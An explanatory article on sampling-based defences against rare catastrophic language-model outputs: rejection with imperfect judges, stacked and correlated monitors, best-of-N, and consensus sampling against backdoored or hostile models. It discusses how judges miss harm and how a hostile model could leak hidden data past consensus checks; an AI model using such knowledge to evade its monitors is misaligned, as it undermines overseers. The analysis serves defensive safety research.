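# Limits of sampling methods for suppressing rare catastrophic outputs of language models

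## Rare harmful outputs and what it means to suppress them by sampling

A large language model generates responses by random sampling, so the same prompt can produce a harmless response one time and a dangerous one another time. Sampling methods for suppressing rare catastrophic outputs change how responses are drawn. The simplest method discards any response that a classifier flags and draws again. Sequential Monte Carlo builds many partial responses in parallel, copying the promising ones and dropping others. Other methods use predictions of harm to alter the distribution they draw from. Many of these techniques predate language models, and physicists and reliability engineers use them to study events that are too rare to wait for.

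Rare harmful outputs matter because language models are used at such large scale. Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026) observe in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* that undesirable outputs are often common in freshly trained models, and that later training and guardrails push them into the tail of the distribution. An output in that tail may never appear during testing yet occur regularly after release. A method that handles common faults well can fail on these rare ones, because examples are scarce and most tests find none.

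### A model as a distribution over responses

For a given prompt, a language model computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). The software draws one token and appends it, and the model computes fresh probabilities for the longer text. The probability of a whole response x, made of tokens x₁ to x_T, is therefore a product:

P(x) = P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × P(x₃ | x₁, x₂) × … × P(x_T | x₁, …, x_T₋₁)

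where every factor also depends on the prompt. Nobody could list all the responses, but the model fixes a probability for each, and anyone with access to its token probabilities can work out the probability of a particular response. This distribution over whole responses is the base model. Many authors keep the term for a model that has had no safety training. In the wider sense it covers any model whose outputs someone wants to control, safety-trained or not, together with decoding settings such as the temperature, which flattens or sharpens the token probabilities.

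The harmful set, H, contains the catastrophic responses, such as working instructions for a weapon or a command that wipes a hospital's records. The base model assigns these responses a total probability p. In practice, a judge determines which responses belong to H, and it may be a classifier, a reward model or a written rule. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) uses a judge that scores responses in five steps from 0 to 1, and counts a score of 0.75 or more as harmful. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) also defines the rare event as a score at or above a threshold.

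Both definitions treat the judge's verdict as correct by definition, which simplifies the mathematics but is risky for safety. A real judge has a miss rate, the share of harmful responses that it passes, and a false-alarm rate, the share of harmless ones that it flags. If p is one in a million, a false-alarm rate of one in a thousand would produce about a thousand false flags for every true one, so the probability of a flag would be almost useless for estimating p.

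### The arithmetic of deployment

If an operator draws n responses, each harmful with probability p, the expected number of harmful ones is n × p. OpenAI (2025) reported that people send ChatGPT more than 2.5 billion messages a day. At one response per message and a p of one in a million, the expected number of harmful responses is more than 2,500 a day. The traffic figure is almost certainly out of date. OpenAI's *Building abundant intelligence* (2026) reports more than one billion active users, up from just over half a billion a year earlier, and says people send roughly 50 percent more messages a day six months after signing up.

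The chance of at least one harmful response differs from the expected number of harmful responses. For n independent draws, each with probability p of being harmful, the chance is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, or about 1 − e^(−np) when p is small. A service that draws a million responses a day at p = 10⁻⁶ averages one harmful response a day, but its chance of producing any on a given day is about 63 percent, since some days have two or more and others have none. In a footnote, Angell and colleagues approximate this chance by np, which equals 1 in their example, but the approximation is accurate only when np is well below 1. At 2.5 billion draws a day and the same p, at least one harmful response a day is almost certain, because the chance of a day without one is around one in 10¹⁰⁸⁶.

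By the same formulas, p would have to fall to 4 × 10⁻¹⁰ to bring the expected count down to one a day, and to about 10⁻¹⁴ to give a 99 percent chance of a whole year without an event. Safety tests sample far too few responses to reliably observe events this rare. Even an event with a probability of one in a million has less than a 10 percent chance of appearing in a test of 100,000 responses.

So far we have treated p as a single number, but each prompt has its own p. The expected daily count of harmful responses depends only on the average across prompts, while the effect of redrawing depends on how the risk is spread among them. If every prompt carries a one-in-a-million risk, redrawing after a harmful response almost always yields a harmless one. If instead one prompt in a million always produces harm and the rest never do, the expected count is the same, but redrawing on that prompt only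 yields another harmful response. Angell and colleagues, who obtained harmful responses from safety-trained models just by repeating the same queries, therefore separate the distribution of inputs from the distribution of outputs. The mathematics below applies to one prompt at a time.

### Two target distributions

A target distribution is the one from which somebody would like to sample. Two of them matter for rare harm, and both come from the base model by conditioning:

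- The harmless target: P(x) / (1 − p) for every response outside H, and zero inside it.
- The harmful target: P(x) / p for every response inside H, and zero outside it.

Dividing by 1 − p or by p makes the remaining responses' probabilities sum to one again without changing their relative odds. *Constrained Adaptive Rejection Sampling* (2025) states the general aim that samples should satisfy a hard constraint and preserve the model's underlying distribution. A filter that replaced every response with the same refusal would satisfy the constraint but would not preserve the distribution.

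*Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues, 2024) writes the target distribution as the base model's distribution multiplied by a potential, a function that scores whole responses, and divided by a normalising constant. If the potential is 1 for harmful responses and 0 for all others, the constant is p, the base model's probability of producing a harmful response. Swapping these values makes the constant 1 − p. A graded potential, such as one that rises with a reward model's score, favours some responses without excluding the rest.

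A target distribution is much easier to write down than to sample from one token at a time. Let v be the probability that a response with a given beginning will end up in H. *Reject, Resample, Repeat* (Golowich, Chen and colleagues, 2026) explains that, for reweighted targets in general, the correct sampler multiplies each next-token probability by the expected score after the token divided by the expected score before it. If v is 10⁻⁶ and a next token would raise it to 10⁻³, the harmful target multiplies that token's base-model probability by about 1,000, while the harmless target multiplies it by about 0.999. So v has little effect on sampling harmless text until the response is much more likely to end in harm, but a sampler aimed at H depends on v from the first token. Calculating v exactly is infeasible because it requires summing over every possible continuation.

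### How far each target lies from the base model

The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest gap between the probabilities they assign to the same event, which equals half the sum of the absolute differences over all outcomes. Bshouty (2020), in *Lecture Note on LCSSX's Lower Bounds for Non-Adaptive Distribution-free Property Testing*, proves that conditioning a distribution on an event moves it by exactly the probability that the event does not occur. For the harmless target, that probability is p. Conditioning removes a total probability of p from the harmful responses and spreads it over the harmless ones, so the absolute differences sum to 2p and the distance is p.

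Because the distance between the two distributions is p, perfect suppression can change the average of any quality score between 0 and 1 by at most p, or one part in a million in the running example. The distributions become easier to distinguish over many draws. For n independent responses, Bshouty's result gives a distance of 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, which is the chance that the base model produces at least one harmful response. The operator of a large service would therefore see the difference between the base model and its harmless version within a day, though one user could hardly tell them apart.

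Some of the theory of steered sampling, including that of Golowich and colleagues, bounds the total variation distance between a sampler's output and its target. Such a bound guarantees an improvement over the base model only if it is smaller than p, because the base model is already within p of the harmless target. A sampler within 0.01 of that target, for example, may still produce harmful responses 1 percent of the time, ten thousand times as often as a base model with a p of one in a million.

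Two further measures, the Kullback–Leibler and chi-square divergences, determine how many samples a reweighting method needs. Both are calculated from the ratio of target probability to base probability. Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, A, B and C, with probabilities 0.60, 0.39 and 0.01, and only C is harmful. The harmless target gives A about 0.606, B about 0.394 and C zero, so the ratio is 1/0.99, or roughly 1.01, for both A and B. The harmful target gives C a probability of 1, so its ratio is 100. The Kullback–Leibler divergence of the target from the base model is the average natural logarithm of the ratio over draws from the target. The chi-square divergence is the average ratio over the same draws, minus 1.

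| Target | Total variation | Kullback–Leibler | Chi-square |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless, p = 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01005 | 0.0101 |
| Harmful, p = 0.01 | 0.99 | 4.6 | 99 |
| Harmless, p = 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁶ | about 10⁻⁶ | about 10⁻⁶ |
| Harmful, p = 10⁻⁶ | 0.999999 | 13.8 | 999,999 |

Both divergences depend on direction. Each is infinite when measured from the harmless target to the base model, because the base model can produce C and the harmless target cannot.

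Importance sampling draws from one distribution, the proposal, and reweights the draws to represent another, the target. Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, showed that in a fairly general setting the number of samples needed is about e raised to the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the target from the proposal. *Bayesian Update with Importance Sampling* (2020) centers on the chi-square divergence, which is also tied to the effective sample size, roughly the number of equally weighted samples that a weighted set is worth. With the base model as the proposal and the harmful target, both approaches give 1/p, because the ratio of target to proposal probability is the same for every response in H. For the harmless target, the figure is about one. Beh, Flayac and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling*,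 give a sharper condition for the harmful case: as p shrinks, plain sampling gives a reliable relative estimate only if n grows fast enough for np to increase without limit. When p is one in a million, this means at least about a million draws.

### Suppressing, finding and measuring

Suppressing harmful outputs means delivering responses from the harmless target, or from something close to it. Finding them means producing members of H, either for red-teaming (deliberate attempts to bring out bad behaviour) or as training data. Measuring them means estimating p. Dorman and colleagues distinguish finding from measuring, which they call exploration and estimation, but discussions of AI safety often treat progress on one of the three tasks as progress on the others.

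*Fast Controlled Generation from Language Models with Adaptive Weighted Rejection Sampling* (2025) states that the expected computation needed to draw responses until one meets a constraint is inversely proportional to the probability of meeting it. If the probability p of a harmful response is one in a million and the judge is perfect, getting a harmless response takes 1.000001 draws on average, while getting a harmful one takes a million.

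Success at one task may bring no progress on the others. An operator with a perfect judge could suppress every harmful output without seeing an example first or knowing p. A red team that has collected a hundred harmful responses from a modified model still does not know whether the base model produces such responses once in a thousand draws or once in a trillion. An accurate estimate of p does not make anyone safer until someone acts on it.

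Estimating p is difficult even for someone who is good at finding harmful outputs. The harmful target would be the ideal proposal, and Beh and colleagues note that it gives the exact answer with zero variance. But the weight on each of its draws is p itself, so computing the weight requires already knowing p. Drawing from the base model avoids this circularity but requires many more samples. For a p near 10⁻⁵, Liu and colleagues estimate that it takes around a million, nearly all of them harmless and uninformative.

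Suppression depends on the harder tasks through its judge. It is easy only for an operator whose judge recognises harmful responses, and developers need examples from H both to build such a judge and to measure its miss rate. If those examples are too scarce, the judge will have unknown faults and some harmful responses will get through. The residual risk is the probability that a response is truly harmful after the method has been applied, and it can remain well above zero even when the sampler works exactly as designed.

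Sampling methods change which responses come out but not the model's trained parameters. Anyone who runs the same model without the sampler gets the original p, which matters most for models whose parameters are public. If developers train on the samples, however, the parameters do change, and the result is a new base model with its own p. Zhao and colleagues describe sampling undesirable outputs as a useful component of harmlessness training.

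## Rejecting and re-drawing outputs with an imperfect judge

The simplest way to sample from the harmless target is rejection sampling. The operator draws a whole response from the base model and submits it to the judge. If the judge passes the response, the operator delivers it, and otherwise discards it and draws another. *Syntactic and Semantic Control of Large Language Models via Sequential Monte Carlo* (Loula, LeBrun et al., 2025) treats rejection sampling as the special case in which every response scores either 0 or 1. With a perfect judge, the delivered responses follow the harmless target exactly, because discarding one response does not change the relative odds of the others.

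Real judges have a miss rate m and a false-alarm rate f. A single draw is harmful and passes with probability p × m, and it is harmless and passes with probability (1 − p) × (1 − f). Write s for the sum of these two, which is the chance that a draw ends the process. For the k-th draw to deliver a harmful response, the judge must flag the first k − 1 draws and then miss a harmful one, which has probability (1 − s)ᵏ⁻¹ × p × m. Summing over every k gives p × m / s, or

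residual risk = p × m / (p × m + (1 − p) × (1 − f))

If p = 0.0001, m = 0.05 and f = 0.01, the numerator is 0.000005 and the denominator is 0.989906. The residual risk is therefore about 5 in a million, compared with 100 in a million for the base model. At 2.5 billion responses a day, the expected number of harmful ones falls from 250,000 to about 12,600.

The formula is easier to read in terms of odds, because rejection multiplies the odds of harm by m / (1 − f), whatever p is. A false-alarm rate of 1 percent hardly matters, but a rate of 50 percent would double the remaining odds of harm compared with no false alarms, because the judge would discard half of the harmless responses while still missing the same share of harmful ones.

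### What drawing again adds

None of this reduction comes from the re-draws. Suppose the operator allows at most N draws and refuses to answer if the judge flags them all. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, derives an exact formula for the chance that this kind of procedure delivers a correct answer. With "harmful" in place of "correct", it becomes

chance of delivering a harmful response = (p × m / s) × (1 − (1 − s)ᴺ)

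The probability that a catastrophic output reaches the user is p × m with one draw, or 5.00 in a million in the example, and rises to 5.05 in a million with unlimited draws. Re-drawing is useful because it gives the user an answer instead of a refusal, but all of the reduction in risk comes from judging the first draw.

In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) made the same point about computer programs. They studied systems that sample programs until one passes a set of unit tests, and showed that resampling cannot lower the probability that a faulty program passes. That probability limits accuracy, however much computation is used. They also found that the rate at which the systems returned faulty programs rose with the number of attempts, even though the draws were independent. They attributed this to differences in task difficulty.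 Models solve easy tasks within a few attempts, so later attempts go mostly to hard tasks, where a passing program is more likely to be wrong.

Prompts differ in risk in the same way, and the effect can be severe. Suppose one prompt in 10,000 always produces a harmful response and the rest never do. The average p is still 0.0001. With the same judge as before, each draw on the bad prompt has a 5 percent chance of being accepted, so redrawing eventually lets a harmful response through. Averaged over all prompts, the risk is 5 in a million with one draw, 40 in a million with up to ten, and 99 in a million with up to a hundred. With no limit on draws, it is 100 in a million, the same as for the base model.

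Real risk presumably lies somewhere between this case and a uniform p, but tasks in other domains vary widely in difficulty. Iyengar reports that Llama-3-8B-Instruct solves problems from a mathematics benchmark 27 percent of the time on average. If all the problems were equally hard, ten tries would solve 96 percent of them, but the measured solve rates give 61 percent. It therefore makes sense for an operator to treat a flag as evidence about the prompt. In the example with one bad prompt in 10,000, a single flag raises the chance that the prompt is bad from 0.01 percent to about 0.9 percent. Refusing after two or three flagged draws keeps most of the benefit of redrawing.

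The number of draws worth making also depends on how much harm a bad output does if the judge accepts it. When Stroebl and colleagues set the harm from a faulty program at four times the benefit of a correct one, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models they plotted, even with free computation. When the harm was set high enough, the best number was zero. With a residual risk of 5 in a million, answering is worthwhile only if a harmful response does less than about 200,000 times as much damage as a harmless one does good. That condition is easy to meet for a recipe or a line of code, but it may well fail for a working weapon design.

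### Two very different bills

With a perfect judge, getting a harmless response takes 1/(1 − p) draws on average, and getting a harmful one takes 1/p. In the running example, these averages are 1.0001 and 10,000 draws.

An imperfect judge widens the gap in work between suppressing harmful responses and collecting them. Delivering a response now takes 1.01 draws on average, and false alarms account for nearly all of the excess over one. Collecting harmful responses takes about 10,500 draws for each one the judge catches, and the collector must then pick it out from about 106 flagged responses, of which 105 are harmless. Suppression requires no sorting because all flagged responses can be discarded.

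### How often judges err

The example's miss rate of 5 percent is close to the best that independent testers have measured. *BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026) compared 33 moderation systems from 17 developers, and the best of them detected 93 to 96 percent of harmful content, a miss rate of 4 to 7 percent. These figures may overstate how well judges perform, because the test excluded borderline requests and took its harmful responses from a model chosen to write them. In the formula, m is the share of a particular base model's harmful responses that the judge misses, with each kind of response weighted by how often the model produces it. A safety-trained model's harmful responses are the ones that training failed to eliminate, and nobody has shown that judges recognise these as easily as the ones in the test.

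*Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) measured both kinds of error on the same set of items, about 200 from each of seven benchmarks. Half of the items were harmful. The last two columns of the table below show the results of applying the formulas above to some of the general-purpose models tested.

| Model used as judge | Miss rate | False-alarm rate | Odds of harm multiplied by | Draws per delivered response |
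|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.075 | 0.272 | 0.10 | 1.4 |
| gpt-5.4-mini | 0.194 | 0.097 | 0.21 | 1.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.261 | 0.151 | 0.31 | 1.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.077 | 0.848 | 0.51 | 6.6 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.541 | 0.098 | 0.60 | 1.1 |

Llama-3.1-8B misses few harmful items but would only halve the odds of harm, because it also flags most harmless content. Many of the benchmark items are prompts or short statements, so the table is better for illustrating the trade-off than for predicting how an output filter would perform. Hu also tested moderation classifiers, which raised fewer false alarms than the general-purpose models, but several missed more harmful content outside the categories their documentation covers.

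Developers are under pressure to reduce false alarms, which annoy users, but in rejection sampling the added risk can outweigh the benefit. In an early experiment for *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026), an output classifier, the developers relabelled 19,033 borderline responses as safe. The false-alarm rate halved, but the share of harmful responses caught fell by 17 percentage points, apparently because the classifier had begun to treat whole topics as safe. If the judge in the running example changed in this way, m would rise from 0.05 to 0.22 and the residual risk would more than quadruple, while the number of draws would fall by only half a percent. To fix the problem, the developers paired every safe training example with an unsafe one that answers the same prompt and is similar in vocabulary and length.

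A miss rate can also change when the base model changes, even if the judge stays the same. Across 17 models writing code, Iyengar found that the share of wrong programs passing a fixed set of tests rose with the model's ability, from 1.5 percent for Vicuna-7B to 31 percent for GPT-4o. Under 16 of 19 reward models, wrong answers from a larger Llama model also passed a fixed threshold more often than those from a smaller one, though re-tuning the threshold for each model removed the difference. Both results concern incorrect answers, and it is unknown whether harmful responses follow the same pattern. Still, an operator who upgrades the base model should measure m again.

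### Stacking judges

If one judge misses 5 percent of harmful responses, it is tempting to add another and deliver only what both of them pass. Were their errors independent, the miss rates would multiply, to 0.25 percent. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the general formula for two models accepting the same false claim, and it carries over directly to two judges passing the same harmful response:

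joint miss rate = m₁ × m₂ + ρ × √(m₁(1 − m₁)) × √(m₂(1 − m₂))

Here ρ is the correlation between the judges' errors on harmful responses, 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if they are identical. The rate at which both judges miss a harmful response cannot exceed the smaller of their two miss rates. For judges that miss 10 and 5 percent, it is 0.5 percent if their errors are independent and could be as high as 5 percent, in which case the weaker judge catches nothing that the stronger one misses.

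Gorbett and colleagues measured ρ for pairs drawn from 15 open-weight models. For one kind of classifier that reads a model's internal activations, the correlation was 0.36 within model families and 0.26 across them. If two safety judges each have a 5 percent miss rate, and we guess that their correlation is also 0.26, their joint miss rate is about 1.5 percent. The second judge then cuts the residual risk by a factor of 3.4, compared with 20 if the judges' errors were independent.

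The shortfall from correlated errors gets worse as judges improve. If two judges each miss a fraction m of bad outputs and their errors have correlation ρ, the second judge also misses a fraction m + ρ(1 − m) of the bad outputs that the first one missed. This fraction approaches ρ as m becomes small. If ρ stays at 0.26, adding the second judge can never reduce the risk by as much as a factor of four, however good both judges are. In Gorbett and colleagues' data, correlation accounted for only about half of the shared errors, because the models erred often enough to share many errors by chance. With a miss rate of 1 percent, correlation would account for about 26 times as many shared misses as chance. Pairing models from different families barely helped in the same data.

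Pairwise correlations do not determine how often three or more judges all fail together. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, proves that groups of models with the same error rates and the same pairwise correlations can differ in this joint failure rate, which is the rate that matters when any judge can veto a response. Chen found that all 67 models tested failed on the same 17 of 330 mathematics problems, or 5.2 percent, about 2.5 times the rate predicted from the pairwise correlations. With only 17 such problems, the margin of error is wide (3.0 to 8.1 percent).

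In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from, contradicts or is neutral towards another. Individually, the models disagreed with the human majority on 28 to 36 percent of items. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, where fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent. Requiring all nine to fail therefore reduced errors about sixfold, far less than nine independent judges would have. Kohli calculated that the panel carried about as much information as 2.2 independent votes.

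Models also tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that when two models both answered a benchmark question wrongly, they gave the same wrong answer about 60 percent of the time, and more often if both models were accurate. Majority voting can reinforce a shared mistake. Of the 11,015 wrong mathematics answers in Iyengar's data, a third were accepted by at least six of eight judges, and replacing one judge call with a majority vote of nine calls raised the share of wrong answers accepted from 50.7 to 53.4 percent. On graduate-level science questions, the same change reduced that share by a quarter.

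Some evidence points the other way. In *Benchmarking and Exploring the Capabilities of LLMs for Attack Investigations* (2026), five models examined records of computer intrusions, and most false positives came from only one or two of them. This is encouraging for reducing false positives, but it is weak evidence about misses, which the researchers excluded because a model that overlooks an attack often leaves nothing to compare.

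None of these studies measures joint misses on rare catastrophic responses, which operators need to know. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) observes that researchers generally combine language-model safeguards without measuring whether their errors are independent. It also notes that if an attacker tailors a separate input to each safeguard, there is no common set of inputs on which to compute a correlation.

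The way judges are combined also affects how many bad outputs they miss. *PGuard* (2026) describes a cascade in which a fast judge checks all traffic and passes only flagged content to a slower, more careful judge. This saves money and can clear false alarms, but the careful judge never receives what the fast one missed, so the combined miss rate is at least that of the fast judge. If each judge misses 5 percent independently and the slow judge can overrule a flag, the combined rate is almost 10 percent.

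### Best-of-N

Many systems use the judge's score to choose among responses instead of comparing it with a threshold. Best-of-N draws N responses and returns the one with the highest score. It is popular because it improves average quality, but it has a weakness in the tail that plain rejection lacks.

Best-of-N can raise the probability of any set of responses by at most a factor of N over the base model, however bad the judge is. Let A be any set of responses, with probability q under the base model. The returned response is one of the N draws, so it can lie in A only if at least one draw does. The chance of that is 1 − (1 − q)ᴺ, which is at most N × q.

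The bound is nearly attainable. Suppose p is one in a million, N is 100, and the judge fails to recognise harmful responses and scores them above all harmless ones. Best-of-N then returns a harmful response whenever any of the 100 draws is harmful, which happens about once in 10,000 times. A service delivering a million responses a day would go from an average of one harmful response a day without best-of-N to about 100 with it. If the judge instead scored every harmful response below every harmless one, best-of-N would return a harmful response only when all 100 draws were harmful, which has probability 10⁻⁶⁰⁰. For a given p and N, the risk therefore depends on how the judge ranks harmful responses, which it has hardly ever seen.

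This can happen even when the judge ranks most harmful responses correctly. Suppose it puts 95 percent of them at the very bottom and the other 5 percent at the very top. Best-of-100 then returns a harmful response about 5 times in a million, five times the base model's rate. Rejection with the same miss rate would reduce the rate to about 5 in 100 million. For this judge, best-of-N is worse than using no judge once N exceeds 20. In general, the break-even N is about 1/m, where m is the miss rate.

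*Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) bounds how far the average quality of best-of-N outputs can fall below that of a chosen comparison distribution. The bound has two terms. The first shrinks as N grows, roughly in proportion to C/N. Here C, the coverage coefficient, is the average ratio of comparison probability to base-model probability, over draws from the comparison distribution. The second term is √(N × ε²), where ε² is the judge's mean squared error over the base model's responses. It grows with N because more draws reach further into the tail, where the judge's errors are less constrained. The paper also constructs cases in which the loss grows at this rate.

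When harm is rare, improving the coverage term helps little. The coverage coefficient of the harmless target is 1/(1 − p), which is practically 1, so a single draw already covers it. The error term can be small even when the judge is dangerous. The judge in the bad case above is wrong by a full point on one response in a million and exactly right on all the others, so its mean squared error is 10⁻⁶ and it would do very well in any ordinary validation.

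In experiments by Huang and colleagues on school mathematics problems, best-of-N first improved accuracy and then reduced it as N increased. They propose an alternative that accepts a response with a probability that rises with how far its score exceeds a threshold. A parameter β, separate from N, limits how strongly the method favours high scores, so it can multiply a response's probability by at most roughly the range of the scores divided by β, however many responses the system draws. With scores between 0 and 1 and β = 0.1, a harmful response that the judge wrongly scores highly could become at most about ten times as likely. The method's guarantee concerns average reward, which a tenfold increase in a one-in-a-million event would barely change. Consensus sampling, which compares several models' probabilities instead of relying on a score, has a bound on risk.

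Whether choosing the top-scoring accepted response beats choosing one at random depends on the judge. In Iyengar's comparison, one combined score picked correct answers to mathematics problems 86 to 93 percent of the time, against about 81 percent for selection by judges' verdicts. On the science questions, it picked correct answers only about 43 percent of the time, less often than a single judge call did. An operator can test this for common errors with a small labelled sample, but such a sample will contain no one-in-a-million responses. It is safer to first reject responses the judge flags as harmful and then rank the rest, keeping N small, because the factor-N bound then applies to the risk that remains after rejection instead of to p.

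### Text already sent and actions already taken

Rejection works only if the operator can discard a response before it has any effect. Chat services usually display text as the model produces it. *SentGuard* (2026) points out that judging complete responses therefore either delays delivery or exposes unsafe text before anyone can intervene. Its own judge works sentence by sentence and detected 90.5 percent of unsafe cases within two sentences, with a false-alarm rate of 7.41 percent. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes a judge that works token by token. In nearly 86 percent of cases, its first flag fell inside the sentence that human annotators had marked as unsafe. On responses that included the model's reasoning, it caught about 67 percent within the first 128 tokens.

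When a judge stops a response partway through, the user keeps the text already shown, so the response is not fully rejected. Holding back a few sentences at a time delays the response but lets the judge reject some text before the user sees it. The judge still has to decide without the rest of the response, and *FreoStream* (2026) cites this missing context as the reason judges block sensitive but harmless content and miss some attacks.

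The operator also cannot safely keep the part already displayed and re-draw only the remainder. The residual-risk formula still applies, with p replaced by v, the probability that a response with this beginning ends in the harmful set. If v is 0.999 and the operator re-draws until something passes, the judge from the running example leaves a residual risk of 98 percent, because almost every continuation is harmful and almost all those that pass are harmful outputs the judge missed. Starting again from an empty response would avoid the bad beginning, but the user has already read it.

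Rejecting and re-drawing outputs is more limited for agents, which are models that act through software tools. An operator can reject a proposed command like any other text, but re-drawing cannot undo a payment or a deletion once the software has carried it out. The judge must therefore predict the consequences from the proposal alone, and some harms come from a sequence of steps that each look innocent. Rejecting whole sequences would require running them to the end first, which is feasible in a disposable copy of a database but not with a bank or someone else's inbox.

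Risk also accumulates over long tasks. An agent that takes 1,000 irreversible actions, each with an independent residual risk of 5 in a million, has about a 0.5 percent chance of at least one catastrophe.

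## Sampling schemes that come with a proved safety bound

Rejection depends on a judge that can recognise harm, but some harms are invisible in the output. A program can contain a security hole that no reviewer would find, and an ordinary-looking image can carry a secret message. *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) cites proofs that inspection alone cannot reliably detect such messages. Its method compares the probabilities that several models assign to the same response, without using a judge. The reasoning is that a response is more likely to be safe if several models could have produced it.

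### Consensus sampling

An operator has k models and believes that at least s of them are safe, without knowing which ones. For each prompt, the procedure is:

1. Pick one of the k models at random and draw a response from it.
2. Compute the probability that each of the k models assigns to this response.
3. Accept the response with a probability equal to the mean of the s smallest values divided by the mean of all k.
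4. After a rejection, go back to step 1. After R rejections, abstain, which means giving no answer.

Suppose there are three models, s is 2, and only three responses are possible. Response C is harmful. Models 1 and 2 almost never produce it, but model 3, which an attacker controls, produces it 90 percent of the time.

| Response | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Mean of two smallest | Mean of all three | Chance of acceptance |
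|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.05 | 0.225 | 0.35 | 0.64 |
| B | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.05 | 0.225 | 0.35 | 0.64 |
| C (harmful) | 0.000001 | 0.000003 | 0.9 | 0.000002 | 0.30 | 0.000007 |

Picking a model at random and delivering its response would cause harm 30 percent of the time. Consensus sampling draws C just as often but accepts it only about 7 times in a million.

The chance that a round delivers a particular response is the mean of all k probabilities times the chance of acceptance. The mean of all k cancels, leaving the mean of the s smallest. Summing these means over all responses gives Z, the chance that a round ends with an answer, which is 0.45 here. With R = 5, the procedure abstains with probability 0.55⁵, about 5 percent, and delivers C about 4.2 times in a million.

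The same cancellation proves the safety theorem. For any response, the mean of the s smallest probabilities cannot exceed the mean over any fixed group of s models, and the s safest models are one such group. Adding up over the harmful set and over R rounds gives

risk ≤ R × (average risk of the s safest models)

In the example, the bound is 5 × 2 in a million, or 10 in a million. It holds for every possible harmful set at once, so nobody has to define the harmful set in advance. The multiplier also never exceeds 1/Z, about 2.2 here, however many rounds the operator allows. Kalai and colleagues prove that no other procedure can improve either the abstention rate or the worst-case multiplier without worsening the other.

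The probability of abstaining is exactly (1 − Z)ᴿ, which depends on the overlap between the safe models. The overlap of two models is the sum, over all responses, of the smaller of their two probabilities, or equivalently one minus their total variation distance. If two of three models are safe, Z is at least half their overlap, regardless of the third model. Models 1 and 2 overlap by 0.8, so with R = 5 an attacker who controls model 3 can raise the abstention rate to at most 0.6⁵, or 7.8 percent. In general, limiting the abstention rate this way requires a majority of safe models. With s = 1 the risk bound still holds, but an attacker can force the procedure to abstain every time.

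### Probabilities, overlap and shared harms

The operator needs every model's probability for every candidate response, including candidates that other models generated. This rules out models whose providers return only text.

Overlap is a harder requirement, because it can shrink exponentially with the length of the response. Suppose two models assign nearly the same probabilities to the next token at every step, so that the sum of √(p₁p₂) over all tokens is 0.99, where p₁ and p₂ are the models' probabilities for a token. The product of these sums across all steps is an upper limit on the overlap. The limit is 0.7 percent for a response of 500 tokens and 2 in a billion for one of 2,000. If the third model is hostile, a single 2,000-token answer could take a billion rounds.

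Real models may do better than this, since a good model tends to follow the conventions already used in the text. But Kalai and colleagues cite experiments in which even models trained by the same methods overlapped very little. They expect the method to suit short or tightly specified answers, such as yes-or-no decisions and chemical formulas. For longer text, they suggest steering all the models towards a common distribution, such as that of a small, trusted model that receives hints from larger ones. An operator could also multiply the acceptance probability by 2ᴸ, capped at 1, which makes abstention rarer but multiplies the risk bound by the same factor.

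The third difficulty is that models can share harms. If three models each produce a different harmful text once in a million draws, and the other two give that text zero probability, consensus sampling with s = 2 never delivers any of the three, but this protection is lost if all three models produce the same text. If an attacker plants the same backdoor in model 2 of the example, so that it also produces C 90 percent of the time, the chance of accepting C rises from 7 in a million to about 75 percent. Kalai and colleagues therefore expect the method to work better against backdoors than against jailbreaks, because an attacker would have to plant a backdoor in several models, while some jailbreak prompts work on many models at once.

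Requiring models to agree can make a harmful output more likely. Suppose three models have all memorised the same dangerous passage from a public website, but their harmless answers vary in wording. The comparison then removes most of the harmless answers' probability but little of the passage's, so the passage's share of the delivered answers rises by a factor of up to 1/Z.

The experiments test the mechanism more than its use with real, independently built models. In one, Kalai and colleagues used an image model to generate pictures for 30 prompts, and one of the three sources hid a fictitious 20-digit card number in each of its pictures. Consensus sampling returned no picture with a hidden number, and its abstention rate fell from 37 percent with one round to zero with four. With only 30 prompts, the 95 percent confidence interval for the unsafe rate reaches 12 percent. The two honest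 sources were the same model, so they overlapped completely.

A further theorem limits a hostile model to communicating log₂(R + 1) bits per response beyond what the safe models would reveal anyway, which is two bits when R = 3. The limit applies to each prompt separately, so it does not rule out leaking the 67-bit card number over 34 responses.

### Removing the option to abstain

*Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) argues that consensus sampling abstains too often to be useful, and that hostile models can make this worse by assigning low probabilities to good answers. Its alternative, reliable consensus sampling, runs the same R rounds but always returns an answer. If every round fails, the algorithm takes up to s of the rejected candidates, choosing those with the highest acceptance probabilities. It scores each one by summing the k − s largest probabilities the models assigned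 it, then returns the candidate with the highest score.

The new risk bound has an extra term:

risk ≤ R × (average risk of the s safest models) + (1 − Z)ᴿ × ρ

Here ρ is the probability that this final selection returns a harmful response. The paper's proof treats the extra term as negligible because it shrinks exponentially as R grows. That is reasonable when Z is 0.45, but if Z is 0.001 and R is 100, the extra term is still 90 percent of ρ.

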